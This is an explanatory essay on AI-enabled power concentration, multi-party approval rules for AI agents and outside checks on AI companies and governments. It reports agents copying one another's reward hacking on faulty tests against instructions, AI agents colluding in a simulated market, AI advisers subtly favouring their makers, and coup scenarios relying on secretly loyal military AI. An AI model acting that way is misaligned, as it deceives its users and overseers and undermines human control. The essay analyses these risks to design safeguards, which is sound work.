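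Power can also become concentrated legally. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes economic changes and damage to public understanding that could work alongside illegal seizures of power or make them easier.

Workers have bargaining power because employers and governments need them. If AI can do their jobs, a strike no longer stops production, and more income goes to the owners of machines. Governments that collect most of their revenue from AI companies also have less financial reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Political scientists have observed a similar problem in some countries that depend on revenue from oil and other natural resources.

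Public understanding could deteriorate at the same time. People may rely on AI advisers to follow events that move too quickly for them, while those advisers subtly favour the companies that made them, either because a company intended it or because nobody checked what the training encouraged. Hadshar imagines citizens asking their personal AI advisers about a merger between two AI companies. Most of the advisers run on those companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

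*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without anyone plotting it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. It then uses its profits to lobby for laws that make replacement easier, and managers who refuse to replace staff lose business to those who do. The paper's central claim is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation.

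That claim is open to doubt, because retired people in democracies keep considerable influence through voting. But their governments still need the labour and taxes of younger people, so this example does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work was needed. Hadshar adds that elections may come too rarely to influence very fast changes. She told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and might not work at the speed of AI.

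Unlike a coup, gradual concentration of power may have no identifiable leaders and no moment at which soldiers or judges can refuse to cooperate. It could end with a handful of people making all the important decisions, as Hadshar fears, or with no human in charge, as in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

AI could also spread power more widely. Hadshar accepts that competition may keep strong models available to everyone and that AI research may not accelerate enough to give one company a lasting lead. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use agents to check politicians' claims against evidence and their earlier statements. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that AI helps authoritarian leaders repress people on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. These benefits depend on who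 controls the tools. For example, an agent cannot help citizens hold a company to account if that company has trained the agent to protect the company's reputation.

### Commercial misuse and surveillance

A supplier can profit from its control in ways that attract little public attention. Suppose the company whose model runs the insurer's claims agent introduces new terms that let it use the insurer's records to build a competing product. The insurer expects to lose $1.5 million in business as a result, but moving to another model would cost $2 million, so accepting the terms is cheaper even though the insurer gains nothing from them.

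The same company could use personal agents to steer what people buy. If the agents handle 100 million purchases a year and the company earns an extra $2 whenever a user chooses a partner's product, steering one purchase in twenty to a partner would bring in $10 million a year. Each buyer may lose too little to notice, and outsiders can't easily tell a biased recommendation from a poor one.

An agent that reads its user's email, calendar and bank records gives its operator a detailed view of that person's life. Governments could use AI to exploit such information with fewer staff than before. Forethought's report notes that many governments already have legal powers they do not fully use because they lack staff. With AI to do the work, a leader could investigate every political opponent for minor offences while leaving supporters alone.

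People under surveillance can sometimes stop it. According to Gunitsky, a Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Ordinary citizens would probably have had a much harder time ending it.

### Outcomes that no single party should control

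The coup argument depends on forecasts, but many of its precautions are useful even if the forecasts are wrong. They start from a list of outcomes that nobody should be able to bring about alone. Most of the table follows from rules that Forethought's report proposes, and the last row extends the same idea to commercial services.

| Outcome | Who might otherwise bring it about alone |
|---|---|
| Order a large force of autonomous weapons to attack | A head of state or senior officer |
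| Change whose interests a widely used model serves | A developer's chief executive |
| Use the strongest models without safeguards or a record | A senior executive or official |
| Develop and build powerful new weapons | A company or government agency |
| Take over most of an army's AI systems at once | The developer that supplies them all |
| Use government AI against political opponents | The ruling party |
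| Cut off a service that hospitals or banks cannot quickly replace | A cloud provider or model developer |

Giving these powers to a government would not solve the problem. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could, and that he favours some form of joint oversight by several democracies. Hadshar also warns that closer government supervision of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

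Control can be concentrated even when several people or companies appear to share it. Requiring an officer to approve a general's order adds little protection if the general can dismiss that officer. An army that buys drones from three manufacturers still depends on one developer if all three use that developer's models to design and pilot the drones.

Preventing any one group from controlling the strongest models can create other dangers. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that they can't keep a secret advantage. But criminals could then buy a model that is very good at hacking. Forethought's report proposes sharing such capabilities first with the people who defend important systems, and having several parties monitor their use.

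Stopping an autonomous weapon needs different rules from starting one. The report suggests that these weapons should have a human-controlled off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. An officer who sees a drone behaving dangerously should be able to stop it without waiting for approval. But if a coup can succeed while 90% of an army does nothing, a switch that disables the whole army could help a plotter as much as a battalion loyal to the plotter would. One person could safely control the switch for a single unit, but disabling the entire force should require several people's consent.

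## Requiring several parties to agree

Requiring several people to consent before anyone disables an army's AI systems is a form of separation of powers, in which several parties must take part to produce an outcome and none commands the others. James Madison defended separation of powers in 1788 in *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting the proposed US constitution, as protection against a "gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department".

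Madison thought a written division of powers would hold only if each branch of government also had the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. He wanted the members of each branch to depend on the other branches as little as possible for their jobs and pay. The US Constitution therefore forbids Congress to raise or cut a president's salary during their term.

Computer security has a narrower version called separation of duty, in which a sensitive task needs more than one person. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, describes how businesses use it to prevent fraud. One employee authorises an order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. An employee who controlled all three steps could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived. When different people control the steps,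 the same fraud needs accomplices. Chen and colleagues cite both traditions as forerunners of their method for measuring how many participants an AI agent's actions require.

### Approval by k of n parties

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n approvers can approve an action without the rest, and any n − k + 1 can block it. With a two-of-three rule, for example, it takes two approvers to approve an action and two to block it.

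Suppose an action needs approval from k of n approvers, and up to f of them may be corrupt. The corrupt approvers cannot act alone if k is greater than f, and the honest approvers can act without them if n − f is at least k. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1, so protection against two corrupt approvers requires at least five approvers in total.

Cryptography can enforce such a rule. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key so that any k holders can rebuild it, but any k − 1 learn nothing about it. For a two-of-n rule, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can work out the line and therefore the key, but one holder's point is consistent with every possible key. Larger values of k use curves that take k points to determine.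 Whoever combines the points then has the whole key, so some newer systems let the holders sign jointly without assembling it.

The mathematics guarantees only that enough keys were used, not that their holders judged independently. If one company employs all the approvers, its chief executive can order them to approve. Approvers also need their own information. Three clerks looking at the same screen at the insurer would have approved the 400 wrongful refusals just as one clerk did, but a hospital employee could have compared the disputed date with the doctor's file. Finally, approvers must be free to refuse. A software vendor whose contract is up for renewal next month may approve whatever the insurer proposes.

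### What extra approvers gain and cost

Suppose each approver passes a bad action 10% of the time and refuses a good one 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of three approvers pass a bad action if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The same calculation with 0.05 gives the chance that the parties refuse a good action. If all three must agree, a bad action passes with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and a good one is refused with probability 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

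| Rule | Bad actions passed | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three approvers to agree improves on a single approver in both columns, because one approver's mistake no longer decides the outcome. Requiring all three to agree stops nearly every bad action but also blocks about one good action in seven.

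The better rule depends on what each error costs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are bad and each wrongful refusal costs $50 in staff time. Requiring all three approvers instead of two prevents 0.27 bad payments on average and adds 134 wrongful refusals, which cost $6,700. Requiring the third approval is therefore worthwhile only if a bad payment costs more than about $25,000. An insurer could reasonably require two of three approvals for ordinary claims and all three for changes to the bank account that receives a hospital's money.

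These gains disappear if the approvers make the same mistakes. If all three run the same model and always err together, every rule in the table passes 10% of bad actions and refuses 5% of good ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how far models from different companies share their mistakes by asking them to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average in one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

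effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three judges, the result is about 1.4. It measures how much independent information the panel provides but does not predict how often its majority is right.

In the approval example, suppose the approvers share a single judgement in 56% of cases and judge independently in the rest, which produces a correlation of 0.56. Requiring two of three to approve then passes 6.8% of bad actions instead of 2.8%. Requiring all three to approve passes 5.6% instead of 0.1%, and still refuses 9.1% of good actions.

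Models in larger panels also tend to err on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language questions and found that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones. In one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong on 51, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any of the question sets.

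Weaker models can add independence, because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. This panel of 11 was right less often than the three leading models from different companies on one test (91.5% against 93.3%), but more often on another (71.3% against 68.0%). Both papers tested judgements about text, so mistakes could be more or less correlated among models that approve payments or changes to software.

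A different kind of approver, such as a program that applies fixed rules, may be more independent than another model. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, reports that dividing planning, approval, execution and auditing among separate components sharply reduced an agent's harmful actions but also caused 11.1% of harmless tasks to be refused. Jing also cites an industry warning that such divisions fail if agents can approve one another's requests.

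### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Agents can also influence one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions before collecting the data.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. The table shows results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

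| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always as "rejected" | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the workers. This weakens the assumption that copies of one model make the same mistakes, because the model recognised cheats when asked to review them. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated too.

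Even a good reviewer lets more cheating through if its rejections spread the behaviour it rejects. Suppose 1,000 agents submit work to a reviewer that misses one cheat in 172. On average, the reviewer lets through 0.4 cheats if 7% of the agents cheat, and about two if 34% do.

The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. In another experiment, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

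Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

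The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study measured whether workers copied one another, not whether approvers did.

Still, the findings give designers reason to have agents that check one another decide separately. An approver that sees two earlier approvals may treat them as evidence that the action is allowed, and its own vote then adds little. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the workers cannot see, and delivering any warnings before work is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future research. It would weaken accountability, since someone investigating a failure may need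 to see what the reviewer rejected. A system could keep the full record for investigators and hide rejected work from other agents.

### Dividing rule-making, execution and judgement

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing power over a whole economy of agents with different owners, much as a constitution divides power within a state. The system runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and its rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the blockchain.

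| Power | Who holds it | How the others limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules for tasks | AI agents, by vote | Software blocks any rule that exceeds limits set by people |
| Carrying out tasks | Software that follows those rules | It cannot change the rules, and it must commit to a record of its work before anyone evaluates it |
| Judging conduct | A panel of at least five people | It cannot write task rules or run tasks, and members may not judge agents linked to them |

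An agent's proposal needs at least five sponsors and a vote in which 60% of agents take part. Agents decide things such as budgets and deadlines, but people set the size of deposits, the minimum turnout and the conditions for freezing an agent. Every agent has a human owner on record, who loses money if the panel finds that the agent broke the rules.

The division is less complete than the table suggests. Each agent has one vote, so an owner who can afford the deposits for 60 of 100 agents controls the majority. Software can detect agents that rank the proposals similarly, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that it may miss small groups and groups that cooperate only on important votes. Four "clerk" agents register participants, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang assume these clerks are trustworthy and do not analyse what happens if someone takes them over.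 A flaw in a widely used model could also affect the voting agents, the working agents and the tools that check them.

Panel members put up deposits that they can lose for misconduct. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67–80% of the value of the work at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But the deposits deter only people who expect to gain less than the bribes cost. If the work is worth $1 million and the bribes cost $800,000, someone able to seize its full value would still gain $200,000.

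*AgentCity* reports no results from its main experiments, which were still in progress. It predicts, among other things, that self-governing agents in a simulated economy of 200 agents will complete more than 80% of their projects. A pilot with five agents tested only whether the experiment was feasible. The companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), describes the same three branches and works through a hypothetical cross-border payment, but leaves the experiments for later. So far, nobody has shown that this division of powers works better than simpler rules.

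Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a related design in *Institutional AI*, using a simulated market in which two AI agents repeatedly chose how much of several goods to sell. Without intervention, the agents often divided the market between them instead of competing, and half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A written rule against collusion made no reliable difference. When a separate program watched the market and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

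The experiment supports enforcement from outside the agents, but it gives little evidence for separating powers among them. One program applied all the penalties, and the researchers controlled it. In a real market, the firms would have to decide who could change that program and who could override it.

### Why stopping can need fewer parties than starting

When three parties must agree before a system acts, it is dangerous to also require all three to agree to stop it, as the table shows. Its figures are based on the assumption that each party independently misses a real danger 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

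| Who can stop the system | Real danger continues | Needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Only all three together | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Letting any one party stop the system is the same as requiring all three to agree that it may continue, so the first row repeats the figures for unanimous approval. This rule makes sense when a needless stop does little harm and the danger is irreversible. It also allows a faster stop. If a faulty agent pays out $2,000 a minute, one person who can stop it within five minutes limits the loss to $10,000, compared with $120,000 if three people need an hour to confer.

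Each organisation should normally be able to stop its own part without asking anyone. For the shared claims system, the insurer, the hospital and the payment firm could each have the right to pause automatic refusals for a limited time, but two of them would have to agree to extend the pause. If the hospital had noticed the problem on Saturday and used this right, the remaining claims would have waited for staff on Monday.

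Restarting an AI system requires more caution than pausing it, because the fault may still be there. In AgentCity, software freezes an agent when its behaviour differs too much from its usual pattern, and the human panel decides whether to release it. The freeze is fast, though an agent doing unusual but legitimate work may have to wait for at least five people to examine its case.

A party could also abuse its right to pause. The payment firm could pause claims on the day it negotiates its fees, and it could get around a one-hour limit by ordering 24 pauses in a day. The rules could allow each party one pause per incident, require it to give its reasons, and require the other parties' consent for a second pause. They could also make a party pay for the delay if an investigation finds that it used a pause to gain an advantage.

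In the companion paper on AgentCity, human judges would have emergency stops with "unconditional override authority". These stops protect people if agents adopt harmful rules, but they also make control of the panel of judges especially valuable. No such rule limits the cloud provider's power to switch off the machines, and only a backup with another provider would reduce that power.

Some stop commands also remove a safeguard. Turning off a fraud monitor or disabling a hospital's backup system, for example, makes harm easier. Such commands should require approval from as many parties as starting a dangerous action does. An agent that controls a patient's ventilator should not simply halt, so the parties need to agree in advance on how it will stop safely, such as by handing control to a nurse.

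### Delay, deadlock and collusion

Extra approvers cause delay even when everyone agrees. Suppose three people respond independently, each taking an hour on average, and their response times follow the exponential distribution, which is common in models of waiting. The second approval arrives after 50 minutes on average, and the third after 110 minutes. Each extra approval also takes up working time.

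Deadlock is more serious, because it favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. Suppose the insurer, the hospital and the payment firm must all agree to correct the "authorised on" field. The insurer keeps $1 million while the refusals stand, so it can delay the correction or demand a concession. With a two-of-three rule, the hospital and the payment firm could correct the field without the insurer's agreement. But the insurer and the payment firm could use the same rule to impose terms that harm the hospital.

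A good agreement therefore specifies what happens when the parties cannot agree. It could send every claim with a disputed date to a person and refer the dispute to an arbitrator after two days, so that neither side gains much by waiting. The parties could also require unanimity for changes that impose a loss on one of them, and agreement from two of the three for repairs that restore the originally agreed meaning.

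No k-of-n rule protects against k approvers who collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that accomplices cannot count on being chosen together. If software randomly picks two approvers from a pool of ten that includes two accomplices, the chance of picking both is 1 in 45. Random selection works only if a refusal has consequences, because a fraudster who can submit the same request 45 times, with a fresh random draw each time, has about a 64% chance of getting both accomplices at least once.

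## Outside checks on AI companies and governments

A rule that requires several parties to agree gives little protection if one company or government can change the rule by itself. Someone else has to be able to object. How much the objection matters depends on who appoints the objector, what they can see and stop, and who can remove them. Even an auditor who can read every file has a reason to soften the report if the chief executive can dismiss them at any time.

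### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, two special shares carry most of the control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is intended to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, will hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Ordinary shares carry the remaining 49.9%.

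A majority of the founders directs the whole 50.1%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four people can therefore settle any general vote. A Financial Express article reports that each founder will also have 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares. Even if the three outvoted founders persuaded every other shareholder to join them, they would lose by 43.5% to 56.5%, because the other four would add their 6.4% to the special share's 50.1%. By the Banzhaf measure, Founder LLC has all the power in these votes, which include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose.

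The trust can restrain the founders because it chooses most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. However, the trust takes no part in daily operations, so it probably gets much of its information from those directors and from management. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on that committee, where she will help propose the people who oversee the founders.

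When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies after the listing, and votes count as they do on general matters, stockholders could not reach that supermajority without Founder LLC's votes. The founders could then block such a change but would need other shareholders' votes to make one.

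Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a hospital that lost money because of Anthropic's model could not do so unless it owned enough stock. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

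Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Even an outsider who won every vote would need two annual elections to gain a majority of the board. This slows hostile buyers and shareholders who want to replace a bad board equally.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments on safety and control before allowing the change. But at the time, every Foundation director except the committee's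 chair also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

A formal power to remove managers can also fail when somebody uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had authority over the company, but it would have had few employees left if the staff had moved to Microsoft. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they removed a founder whom the staff supported.

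### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Directors and trustees rarely have the skills to test a model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in outside researchers who can. Six companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, had signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the four organisations that OpenAI chose.

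| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |
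| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

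NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports Anthropic's terms for METR and adds that other evaluators get less favorable ones. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, but it still chooses its own evaluators.

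OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what access OpenAI granted and refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential.

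The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If the records do not show the gap and OpenAI will not confirm it, the public would learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

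Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company cannot have the final say over an independent investigation of itself. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

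The four assignments also leave out any check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as Mowshowitz points out. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

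### What redaction does to a finding

On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, report that it had accepted redactions, and describe which of them mattered.

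Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up too. The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the redactions also mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

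This assessment began before the October arrangement, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The newer terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, so METR's first report under them will be a better test of what Anthropic lets the public see.

METR used its freedom to disagree. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could hardly have made that judgement without access.

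Access is also of limited use without enough time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. Cotra raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Auditors compare a claim with a standard, but AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

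Anthropic compares METR to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but the comparison fits only partly. A bank does not choose its examiners, and they can order it to change its conduct, although US law keeps most of their findings secret. METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees who know where to look and are willing to tell them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

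OpenAI says the dismissed researchers mishandled sensitive information by going outside company procedures. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also by Mowshowitz, records the company's statements that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no public details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of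 speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

In a joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's new model designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had reported this to an executive. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to set clear rules for working with them. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

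The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details, but its silence means other employees have to guess which conversations could get them fired. An engineer who is unsure will probably tell an evaluator less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting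 channel.

An outside nonprofit such as METR is not on that list. The law could protect Korbak's warnings to managers if they met its definition of danger, but it would not obviously protect what he told METR. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not meet that definition. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A simple improvement would be to add approved evaluators to the people employees can lawfully tell.

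### The state against the companies

Governments can compel AI companies to do things that outside evaluators can only request. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and, if the state wins, to change its conduct. OpenAI also can't choose the attorney general. But lawsuits take years, which is too slow to keep up with models that change within months.

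The federal government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 showed how much a state can do to a developer and the limits of that power. Early in the year, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such sanctions can also require military contractors to stop using a supplier in their defense work.

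Anthropic went to court. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's directive and the sanction under one of the two laws. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the sanction under the other law. The department could buy from other companies and create difficulties for Anthropic, but these measures did not by themselves give the department the uses it had asked for.

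The June order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models went further, because it restricted the company's other customers. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, until the controls ended, perhaps because a company that sells online cannot quickly establish every user's nationality. Businesses that relied on those models could therefore lose access because of a decision by the US government as well as one by Anthropic.

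Supporters of the Defense Department's position could fairly object that an elected government, not a software supplier, should decide what an army may do. But existing law may permit surveillance that legislators never imagined a machine could carry out on everyone at once. In that case, a supplier's refusal gives legislators time to decide whether to allow it. The refusal restrains the government only until an equally good supplier steps in, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the president's directive.

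### Rules for the government's own AI

Forethought's report proposes that governments make an AI-enabled coup harder by buying AI from several providers, barring officials from using it for partisan ends, and preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to seize power.

Buying from several providers keeps any one company from using the whole state's dependence on it as leverage. It protects less against secret loyalties than it seems to. An army that bought equally from three independent developers would still get a third of its systems from each, and Davidson thinks 10% could be enough for a coup if the rest did not resist. To keep every developer below 10%, the army would need at least 11 of them, and there may not be 11 good ones. With three suppliers, the protection comes mainly from the chance that the other two-thirds of the systems would resist.

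Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses an abusive request. A law that forbids the abuse, whoever supplies the model, would address this problem better than one company's terms.

Enforcing a ban on partisan use requires someone to check the overall pattern of decisions. Suppose a tax agency's AI opens files on 300 of 10,000 donors to the opposition and 30 of 10,000 donors to the governing party. Each file may rest on a real irregularity, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time would find nothing wrong. An auditor would see the tenfold difference only by comparing the two groups, and would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a difference in income.

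That auditor must be able to publish an unwelcome report without being fired. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside US agencies. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An audit of government AI would be harder to stop if a legislature appointed the auditor and the executive could not dismiss them.

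The limit on military command has to apply to groups of officers as well as individuals. If each of 20 officers directs 5% of the AI systems, any two together direct 10%, and a head of state who can lawfully command all 20 directs 100%. Orders to use force inside the country would need approval from someone the head of state cannot dismiss, such as a judge or a legislative leader. Armed forces would resist this requirement in wartime, when delay causes deaths, so the law would have to define such orders narrowly.

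### How the checks compare

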